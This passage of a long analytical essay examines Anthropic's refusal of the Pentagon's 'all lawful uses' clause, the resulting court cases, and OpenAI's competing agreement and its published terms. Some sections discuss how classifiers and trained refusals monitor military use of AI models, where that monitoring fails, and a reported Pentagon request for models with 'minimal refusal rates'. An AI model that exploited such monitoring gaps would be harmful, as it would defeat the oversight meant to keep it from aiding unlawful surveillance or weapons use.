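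He was much less polite in a memo he wrote to employees hours after Trump's post, which was later leaked to The Information. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. He also said the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held its red lines "with integrity". On 5 March he apologised for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his considered views. The memo suggests that his deference to the Pentagon was partly tactical, but it gives no sign that he privately thought the limits were unimportant.

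The concessions Anthropic's chief executive was willing to make are better evidence of what he thinks than his emails with a senior official, since both know that the messages may end up in court. He gave up most of Anthropic's restrictions other than its two red lines. By Michael's account, the company also offered exceptions to those two, so they may have been less absolute in negotiation than they sounded in public.

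In the last email, sent on the morning of 4 March after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote that he had seen Amodei's latest draft and added, "I think we are very close here." Either Michael was ready to accept some form of the limits or Amodei had softened them. Amodei said the next day that the recent talks had been about ways to serve the Pentagon that kept both limits, and about a smooth handover if that failed. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael then denied that any negotiation was active. The record shows that Amodei held both limits up to the deadline and accepted the consequences, but not how strict the limits would have been in a contract that both men signed.

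### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year. That was about 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in September 2025 and about 0.15% in the third quarter of 2026. If Amodei had stood to lose only that contract, we could learn little about him from the refusal.

Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the loss of far more than the contract. Anthropic told the court that if all the government's measures stood, they could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". As an illustration, if Amodei had estimated the loss at $3 billion and the chance of the measures surviving in court at one in four, the expected loss would have been $750 million, more than seven times what the contract could pay in a year.

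The outcome could have been even worse if Hegseth had enforced a ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Google, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, also has Pentagon contracts, so it would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amodei probably doubted, correctly, that a court would allow such a ban, but he could not have been certain on 26 February.

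Anthropic has documented smaller losses than it feared. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. On 26 March, Lin suspended the government's measures under one of the two statutes, which limited the damage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But Anthropic presented the billions as a forecast in its evidence to Lin's court, and it had an incentive to make the forecast large because it was asking judges to intervene.

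Anthropic lost its classified work for the Pentagon. The department cancelled Anthropic's contracts and began removing Claude from military systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon gave itself until 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. This was a serious loss by the founders' own standards, because they justify building powerful AI partly by the influence they gain over how others use it. Amodei's refusal left decisions about military AI to the Pentagon and less demanding suppliers.

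Anthropic did not break completely with the government. In April, Amodei talked to senior White House officials about Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. News reports around that time said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

Anthropic also benefited from refusing. Within days, Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation and called Anthropic's likely harm primarily financial. The judges also saw some evidence that the company had gained financially from its refusal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

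Anthropic's reputation probably improved among people whose opinion matters for recruitment. Its supporters in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) included employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed a brief in a personal capacity, as well as retired military officers and Catholic theologians. Anthropic's own employees probably became more loyal too, though nothing in the court record measures this. The net effect on revenue is unclear, because Anthropic was growing very fast for other reasons and nobody can say how much it would have sold if Amodei had accepted the clause.

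### Why he refused

Principle explains the refusal well. Anthropic had prohibited both uses before the Pentagon demanded its clause, and Amodei kept to the same limits under a specific threat. In January 2026 he published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. He was already negotiating with Michael by then, so he may have written it partly to improve his bargaining position. The older usage policy is better evidence of principle, because Anthropic wrote it when the Pentagon had no objection to it.

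In his memo recommending the designation, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, and giving in on surveillance and killing would have damaged that image, so concern for the brand could also have led it to refuse. But Amodei negotiated for almost three months and repeatedly offered to leave quietly, which a company that mainly wanted a public fight would not have done. The designation also frightened business customers, who bring in far more money than people who download the app out of admiration. A manager thinking only of the brand would have struggled to tell whether refusing would help or hurt it.

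The argument that staff pressure led to the refusal rests mostly on what might have happened. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its stated purpose, and Amodei had good reason to expect that some might leave if he accepted the clause, even if nobody threatened to. The court record contains no petition or wave of resignations at Anthropic, and the limits were in place before the dispute could have provoked either. Staff pressure probably made it harder for Amodei to retreat. But employees chose Anthropic partly for values he had expressed, so those values also contributed indirectly to the pressure.

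Political hostility explains why the administration punished Anthropic better than it explains why Amodei refused the terms. If he had believed that the administration would punish Anthropic whatever he did, he would have had little to lose by refusing. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. But Amodei could not have read that argument in February, when Michael was still sending him draft contracts. Rivals that accepted the Pentagon's terms escaped punishment, which suggests that accepting would have helped.

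Anthropic had more classified work to lose than its rivals, so if government pressure decided what companies do, it should have been among the first to give way. Instead, it was the last of the Pentagon's four frontier AI suppliers to hold out, after Google and xAI had accepted the clause. A forecaster working from the incentives alone would probably have predicted that Amodei would give in. Reading Anthropic's usage policy and his essay would have led them to predict the refusal, and even which two uses he would refuse. Stated values improved the forecast more here than for any of Anthropic's earlier decisions.

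The earlier example of a refused contract put the chance that an opportunist would also have refused at 10%. Because the contract was small and some praise for refusing was predictable, 30% seems a fairer guess, which puts the chance that Amodei is principled at about 67%. That estimate should be higher if the threat of a wider ban would have deterred nearly every opportunist.

Any explanation of the refusal must also account for Anthropic's decision two days earlier to stop promising a pause. Keeping that promise would have let rivals overtake Anthropic in building more capable models. Refusing the Pentagon put revenue and suppliers at risk, but it did not require Anthropic to train or release a weaker model. Amodei may care more about surveillance and autonomous weapons than about pausing. Or he may have expected the courts to protect Anthropic from the government, though they could not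 have protected it from competitors. Both explanations fit what he did, and both imply that his promises are more reliable when keeping them does not slow Anthropic's research.

### Two courts and two reasons

Anthropic won in court in California in August and lost in Washington in September. The two courts applied different statutes to the same events, but they also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

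| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | Two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main reason the Pentagon acted | Anthropic criticised it in public | Anthropic refused a contract term |
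| Result | A permanent ban on enforcing the section 3252 designation and the wider measures | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and contract work |

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for what they say. In a retaliation case, the speaker must show that the law protects the speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government can still win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not merely that it could have.

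Lin found that the government's own statements proved its motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo said that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the same limits for about two years while praising Claude, and nobody on its side had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government replied that it would have designated Anthropic even if the company had refused without saying so publicly. Lin did not believe this, partly because Michael kept negotiating after calling Anthropic a hostile party.

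Lin also found that Hegseth had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and misused section 3252, which covers adversaries who sabotage or subvert military systems. His ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors had no basis in that law. The government won on a claim about the separation of powers and on claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

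The D.C. Circuit's majority read section 4713 more broadly. The law covers the risk that anyone might sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whether or not it intends harm, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. On this reading, ordinary safety training can make a supplier a security risk. The majority also found that the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic advance notice did not affect the outcome.

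According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage". He cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. Both examples look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals the government described to her came from the commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the overseas operation.

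The government's argument had changed by the time the appeals court ruled. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but the government later accepted that the company could not access a model after delivery. It then argued that Anthropic might build hidden limits into a model before delivery. Anthropic called this a designation "in search of a justification", as Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* reported. The newer argument is more plausible, because nobody can fully inspect what training has done to a model. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude itself is no riskier than other such models. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the Pentagon could trust the company.

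Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", and that she did not think Congress had intended this. Henderson does not routinely oppose Hegseth. In May, she sat on another panel in a case about his response to a senator's remarks, and was the only judge who seemed receptive to the government's arguments, according to Law&Crime.

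The courts mainly disagree about whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms or for expressing an opinion. In the spring, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) described the refusal as principled, even noble, but argued that refusing a contract is not itself speech. If that is right, Anthropic had to show that the Pentagon was reacting to what Amodei said about the refusal. He announced and defended his decision in the same statement, so the refusal and his comments on it are very hard to separate. It would help to know how the Pentagon treats a company that refuses without commenting publicly, but neither court had such an example.

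Both courts could be partly right. The Pentagon may have excluded Claude from its own systems because it wanted suppliers that set no conditions, while Trump and Hegseth may have added the wider bans because they were angry at being defied in public. Neither court had to decide whether Amodei was sincere. But under the appeals court's ruling, a supplier can now lose far more than the contract it turns down, so fewer companies will refuse, and a refusal will be stronger evidence of principle.

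### The rehearing request and the share sale

Lin's order blocks the broader measures, but the rulings still let the Pentagon keep Claude out of work done for it. According to Mondaq (2026), a contractor has to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing, and the contractor may still be able to use Claude in unrelated business.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit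 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the day after the government's filing. The company had sold them at $83, and they opened at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion. The opening price was 34% above the sale price, the same gain that some headlines reported. The Tech Portal reported that the shares later fell back from that price, so first-day figures differ depending on when reporters checked.

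Investors knew about the dispute. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the conflict could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protections. Investors evidently did not expect the dispute to ruin the company, but we can't tell from the share price how much they thought it would cost. Even a permanent loss of $3 billion a year would be only about 4% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, and excitement about AI could easily hide a discount of that size.

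The D.C. Circuit's decision on the rehearing request will allow a better estimate. If the court announces it while the shares are trading, any difference between their movement that day and that of similar companies' shares will roughly show how much investors think the designation costs.

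## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The evening before, Altman had told employees that OpenAI, like Anthropic, opposed using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The leaders of both companies had professed these red lines to the Pentagon that week, but only OpenAI reached a deal.

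### From a ban to "all lawful uses"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). When OpenAI deleted those words, it said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It still banned using its models to harm people or develop weapons. According to TechRadar, several OpenAI employees said the Pentagon had used the company's models while the ban was in place, through Microsoft, which had a licence for the technology and its own Pentagon contract.

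In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a prototype contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI talked about improving administration, health care for service members and cyber defence, according to Dawn's *OpenAI wins $200m contract with US military* (2025). The Pentagon's announcement, reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 at signing, and the same procurement record still showed about $2 million at the end of March 2026, so revenue from this contract can't explain much of what OpenAI did next.

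On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would offer ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company accepted the "all lawful uses" clause, which Anthropic was resisting, after months of deliberation over whether employees would tolerate the deployment. Some employees favoured it because they did not want to give xAI's Grok an advantage. OpenAI supplied the public version of ChatGPT with its standard guardrails, whereas Google and xAI had accepted the clause and also removed some restrictions from their models. GenAI.mil handled only unclassified work, so OpenAI's concession was smaller than it would have been on a classified network. Still, OpenAI had accepted the clause 17 days before Altman told his staff about his red lines.

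### What Altman told his staff

In a memo of 26 February, Altman wrote without qualification that OpenAI had long believed AI "should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He added that humans should remain involved in high-stakes automated decisions. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reported that he said in an interview the next day that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and that he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought it really cared about safety.

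In the same memo, Altman said OpenAI would ask for a contract that covered any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and he gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of excluded uses. The exclusion is much narrower than those examples suggest. It covers only what the law already forbids and what cannot be done well from a data centre, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even where the law allowed them. Altman's wording would therefore not exclude a form of mass surveillance that was legal and ran well in a data centre.

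Altman told his staff about a further disagreement with Amodei. According to a summary of the memo in Newser's *OpenAI Chief Jumps Into Pentagon-Anthropic AI Fray*, he saw the dispute as mainly about who makes the decisions, and he thought a private company could not outrank an elected government. Briefly's *Pentagon approves OpenAI safety red lines after dumping Anthropic* quotes him as wanting to do "the right thing, not the easy thing that looks strong but is disingenuous". He expected this might look bad for a while.

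According to Hvylya, The Atlantic found it awkward that Altman was already negotiating with the Pentagon when he publicly sided with Anthropic on weapons. That is a fair criticism of his public remarks, but he did not hide the talks from his employees, who were told about them in the memo.

On Thursday he had written that AI should not be used for autonomous lethal weapons. When he announced the agreement late on Friday, he said it reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). This is a weaker requirement, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets.

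### What the contract forbids

OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February and added new language there on 2 March. The table sorts the published terms by what each limit depends on.

| Use | Published terms | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anything not restricted below | Allowed for "all lawful purposes" | Existing law |
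| Directing autonomous weapons | Forbidden where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Law and the Pentagon's own policy |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Forbidden where the same rules require a human to approve them | Law and the Pentagon's own policy |
| Monitoring Americans' private information | Forbidden if "unconstrained", in line with a list of surveillance laws and orders | Existing law and Pentagon directives |
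| Policing inside the United States | Forbidden except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it | Existing law |
| Domestic surveillance of Americans (added 2 March) | Forbidden if intentional, including with data the Pentagon has bought | The contract itself |
| Use by the National Security Agency (NSA) and other Pentagon intelligence agencies (added 2 March) | Requires a new agreement | An assurance from the Pentagon |
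| Running models on drones or other devices in the field | Outside the agreement, which covers cloud servers only | How OpenAI delivers the models |

None of the terms published on 28 February clearly forbade anything that the law and Pentagon policy allowed. The clause on weapons is the clearest example, because it applies only where some other rule already requires human control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, does not ban them or require a human to approve each attack. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with testing and senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In its summary, OpenAI goes further than the published clause and says there will be "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems".

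OpenAI says that later changes in the law won't matter, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today. Its national security lead said the company had intended "lawful" to mean lawful on the day of signing. *All Lawful Use*, an analysis on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that contract law doesn't usually work that way and that nobody is likely to enforce the clause that way. The published extracts give only modest support to OpenAI's reading. They give an exact date for Directive 3000.09, but only in a sentence about testing. The clause that requires human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle whether later changes matter.

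The March amendment is an improvement. The first version left open the practice that Amodei feared most, in which the government legally buys records about Americans and uses AI to combine them. Legal and policy experts raised this gap soon after the announcement (Fortune, 2026). The new language states that the Pentagon understands the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

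The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow some surveillance of Americans. If an analyst used the model to search purchased phone location data for foreign agents, and the data also covered two million Americans, the Pentagon could say that it was not surveilling the Americans intentionally. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, thought the amendment was better than the original but believed the government could easily get round the word "intentionally". The ban also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting it to what those laws already forbid.

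Excluding the NSA may matter more in practice than the new definition, because the agency specialises in collecting and analysing communications. But OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" the exclusion, and reports this separately from the contract language it quotes. A new agreement could also include the agency.

### Cloud servers, classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI's case for the agreement depends less on the contract than on how the company delivers its models. It runs them on cloud servers and does not install them on devices such as drones. It keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, which includes training the models to refuse some requests and using separate programs, called classifiers, to detect forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are supposed to stay involved. OpenAI says that this arrangement lets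 it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

These controls do more to enforce the red line on autonomous weapons than the one on surveillance. Cloud-only delivery rules out some autonomous weapons, because a drone that may lose its connection can't rely on a model in a distant data centre. A model on a server could still choose targets and send them to weapons that stay connected. Cloud-only delivery doesn't hinder surveillance, because data centres are well suited to searching millions of records. Classifiers may catch a request to track a named American journalist, but they would have difficulty determining whether an anonymous file of phone locations came from Ohio or overseas, or whether the analyst had legal authority to use it.

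OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's", and that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word, which supports OpenAI's claim. But *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), a post by thezvi, reported that Claude Gov also came with trained refusals and monitoring classifiers, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The last point conflicts with Lin's finding, which deserves more weight because it rests on court evidence. Anthropic may still have had more technical safeguards than OpenAI implied.

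The role of OpenAI's engineers is also less clear than the company suggests. According to a contract document dated 27 February and obtained by The Intercept, they will help government employees set up and use the system, and the company can send them to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. Engineers sent to help a customer may notice misuse, but their role makes it awkward for them to stop it. The document's "System Oversight" section might explain their powers, but the government blacked out all of it.

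### Altman's reasons

Altman gave three main reasons for signing, apart from the military's need for good AI. He wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies, he asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, and he believed OpenAI's safeguards could be enforced.

There is little evidence that the agreement eased the government's dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI says it asked the government to try to resolve the dispute and told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, but Anthropic received Hegseth's formal designation five days later. Altman may even have made it easier to punish Anthropic by signing when he did, because the Pentagon gained another supplier for classified work. The effect was probably limited, since Google and xAI had already accepted the clause.

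In his post announcing the deal, Altman wrote that OpenAI was asking for "these same terms" for all AI companies and thought everyone should be willing to accept them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI gave up nothing by asking. Altman's concern for a rival would be much more credible if he had risked the deal by refusing to sign until the Pentagon withdrew its threat against Anthropic. The terms also did not answer Anthropic's objection, because they still included the phrase "all lawful purposes".

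OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready. That may be true, but Axios reported that OpenAI's talks about classified systems sped up during the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". By 2 March he was saying it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026). Altman had something to gain from admitting a widely noticed mistake, but the admission came with better terms.

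### Objections from Amodei, lawyers and OpenAI's staff

Amodei apologised for the tone of his leaked memo about the agreement, but his public statements contain the same basic objection. He argues that the law lags behind AI. If so, a company that ties its limits to existing law permits the abuses that the law fails to prevent. Tech Policy Press similarly criticised OpenAI for treating compliance with the law as sufficient protection.

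OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out. But OpenAI amended the contract four days after Altman's memo, which suggests that the first version had not settled what "mass surveillance" covered. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a former CIA lawyer who describes the piece's perspective as "fairly hawkish" contrasts the companies much as Amodei did. The lawyer writes that Anthropic wanted limits "beyond what the law strictly requires", while OpenAI "seems to have agreed to some terms".

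OpenAI executives, including Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security work, answered many critics in posts on X. The Intercept (2026) argued that the executives were asking the public to take the company's word for what the unpublished parts of the contract contained. OpenAI published more of its contract than Anthropic did of its own, but it chose which parts to publish.

Some OpenAI employees objected. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that about 70 had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter supporting Anthropic, and The Atlantic later counted nearly 100. OpenAI employed thousands of people by 2026, so the signers were a small minority, and unlike the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, theirs did not threaten the company's survival.

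Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March because she disagreed with the agreement, according to 72news.ru's *Бывший министр армии США стал советником в OpenAI* (2026). Giving up a senior job is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature. OpenAI revised the contract on the first working day after the announcement. Staff pressure, bad publicity and the legal criticism are all plausible reasons for the speed, but the order of events doesn't show which of them mattered.

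### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026 The Intercept published a document, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, that appeared to contradict OpenAI's claim that it would not remove safeguards for the Pentagon. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract version labelled P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models". The document defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

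The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing in the papers it received marked this one as a draft. A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February indicates that they agreed that day to an expanded version also labelled P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document containing it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but did not say when.

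OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower than Evans's, because a contract replaced by a later version might not count as active. The 27 February update has a section with the same heading on Mission Models, but the government blacked out its text.

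By late November 2026 neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI had released the final text of P00003. The lawyer's first answer is the best evidence that the parties signed the clause, but the lawyer may have been looking at the wrong file. OpenAI's flat denial is also some evidence, because the government has promised to release a document that could expose it as a lie. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its interpretation should be read with care, though it published the denials in full.

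Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant a model with few safeguards or none. It may have a milder meaning, since soldiers can't use a model that refuses every request that mentions a missile. Anthropic too had built a special version of Claude with looser rules for government work. If OpenAI struck the clause, it turned down a customer's request in private, with no audience to impress, which would be better evidence of its values than anything Altman said in public that month. If it signed the clause, Altman's memo and OpenAI's later claim about safeguards both look much worse.

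### What "autonomous weapons" had come to mean by July

OpenAI published a fuller policy, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), on 8 July. It had consulted employees from several teams and David Kris, an outside national security expert. The company described the February restrictions as consistent with its new principles. The principles show how much the red line on weapons differs from the sentence in Altman's memo.

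OpenAI now opposes the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", a phrase very close to the wording of the Pentagon's directive. OpenAI explains that humans must decide what type of target a system may engage, for how long, over what area and under what constraints, but need not decide on every action. Within those limits, the system could apparently select and attack a particular target by itself. Under the principles, uses related to targeting are also "not categorically disallowed", although they require closer scrutiny when a system performs a critical part of the work.

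There are good arguments for this position. Some defensive weapons have to react faster than a person can, and a human who approves hundreds of targets an hour may exercise less judgement than one who sets strict limits beforehand. OpenAI makes a version of the second argument when it says human review must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". But anyone who read in February that AI should not be used for autonomous lethal weapons would not have expected OpenAI to permit this.

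On surveillance, the principles go beyond the law in a few places. OpenAI says it won't support domestic use of AI to retaliate against people for the lawful exercise of their rights, or to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and use those traits against them. These limits don't depend on whether a statute forbids the practice. OpenAI also opposes "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, but doesn't say whether it would oppose a very broad programme that the authorities had authorised.

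OpenAI also says it supports laws to restrict the riskiest military uses of AI, and in August it started a programme to help oversight bodies (OpenAI, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). Both fit Altman's view that elected institutions should decide. In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, to advise it on national security (Business Standard, *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*). The hire fits both Altman's view and an ordinary wish to sell more to armies.

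### Why the same red lines led to different decisions

Altman and Amodei do seem to differ in at least one value: how far a company should follow its own judgement when the law allows something it thinks wrong. Amodei refused to assist with surveillance that he believed Congress should have banned. Altman told his staff that companies should not overrule elected governments, and OpenAI said in its July statement that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". That principle is respectable, and Altman stated it before he signed the agreement, but it also allowed him to sign.

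The two leaders also disagree about what best protects a red line. Anthropic had no control over Claude after delivery, so it had good reason to insist on the contract's wording. OpenAI ran its models on servers and kept its classifiers, so it had less reason to worry about the wording. Each leader's view fits the way his company delivered its product, and may have resulted from it.

This disagreement about methods can't explain everything, because a company can ask for both strict wording and technical controls. OpenAI asked for strict wording only after the criticism began, and it got a ban on using purchased data within three days. Either the Pentagon would have given Altman more if he had pressed harder on 27 February, or it thought the new wording would hardly constrain it.

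Anthropic and OpenAI were in sharply different commercial positions. Anthropic had classified work to lose and a written policy that it would have had to abandon publicly. OpenAI had no classified contract to defend and could take Anthropic's place. It was also raising $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, according to Asianet Newsable. The Pentagon contract could bring in at most 0.2% of that $110 billion, but a designation like Anthropic's could have frightened investors, so good relations with the government were worth far more to OpenAI than the contract.

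Based on incentives alone, we would have expected both companies to accept the clause. OpenAI did and Anthropic did not, so we learn less about Altman from his signature than about Amodei from his refusal. In the invented example used earlier for the Pentagon dispute, 60% of principled leaders and 30% of opportunists would refuse, so 40% and 70% would sign. With those numbers, a signature lowers the chance that a leader is principled from 50% to about 36%. Even that is too harsh on Altman, because he obtained some protections and may sincerely believe that the decision belonged to the government.

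Someone forecasting from Altman's red lines alone would have wrongly expected a contract with firm bans. A forecaster who knew that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" on 9 February, and who had read the memo's passage about cloud deployments, could have predicted the agreement almost exactly. Altman's stated negotiating terms and what he had already signed both helped predict the agreement, while his statement of belief added little.

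Incentives do not explain all of OpenAI's choices, though. On GenAI.mil, OpenAI kept the guardrails that Google and xAI had partly removed, and in March it accepted a limit on selling to the NSA. Values could explain these choices, but so could fear of how the staff would react. Serving the NSA would not in itself breach either leader's principles, since the agency had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos by April. If the NSA asks for OpenAI's models, Altman will have to decide whether to include the March wording on surveillance in the new agreement, where it would actually restrict the customer's work.

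## Google and xAI after their leaders' pledge against autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, announced its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Signers declare that the decision to kill someone should never be left to a machine. They promise not to take part in or "support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which kill people without a human decision. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, named Hassabis, Musk and Google DeepMind itself among the signers. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* also named Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis.

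The pledge, as Conn describes it, doesn't cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons, but it otherwise allows no exceptions. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons mostly disappears once AI models are reliable enough. The pledge's signers also had a moral objection that better engineering doesn't resolve, which is that there might be nobody to blame when a machine decides to kill.

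All four men went on to lead AI work at companies that later let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. Hassabis and Legg stayed at Google DeepMind, and Musk founded xAI. Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Microsoft accepted similar terms.

A leader in this position may have changed his mind for reasons he has stated, or he may still hold his old view but lack the power to impose it. He may also have sacrificed nothing by making the promise, in which case it never showed what he would give up to keep it. This last explanation can be true alongside either of the others, because it concerns how strong the signature was as evidence, while they concern why the company later acted as it did.

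### Project Maven and Google's 2018 principles

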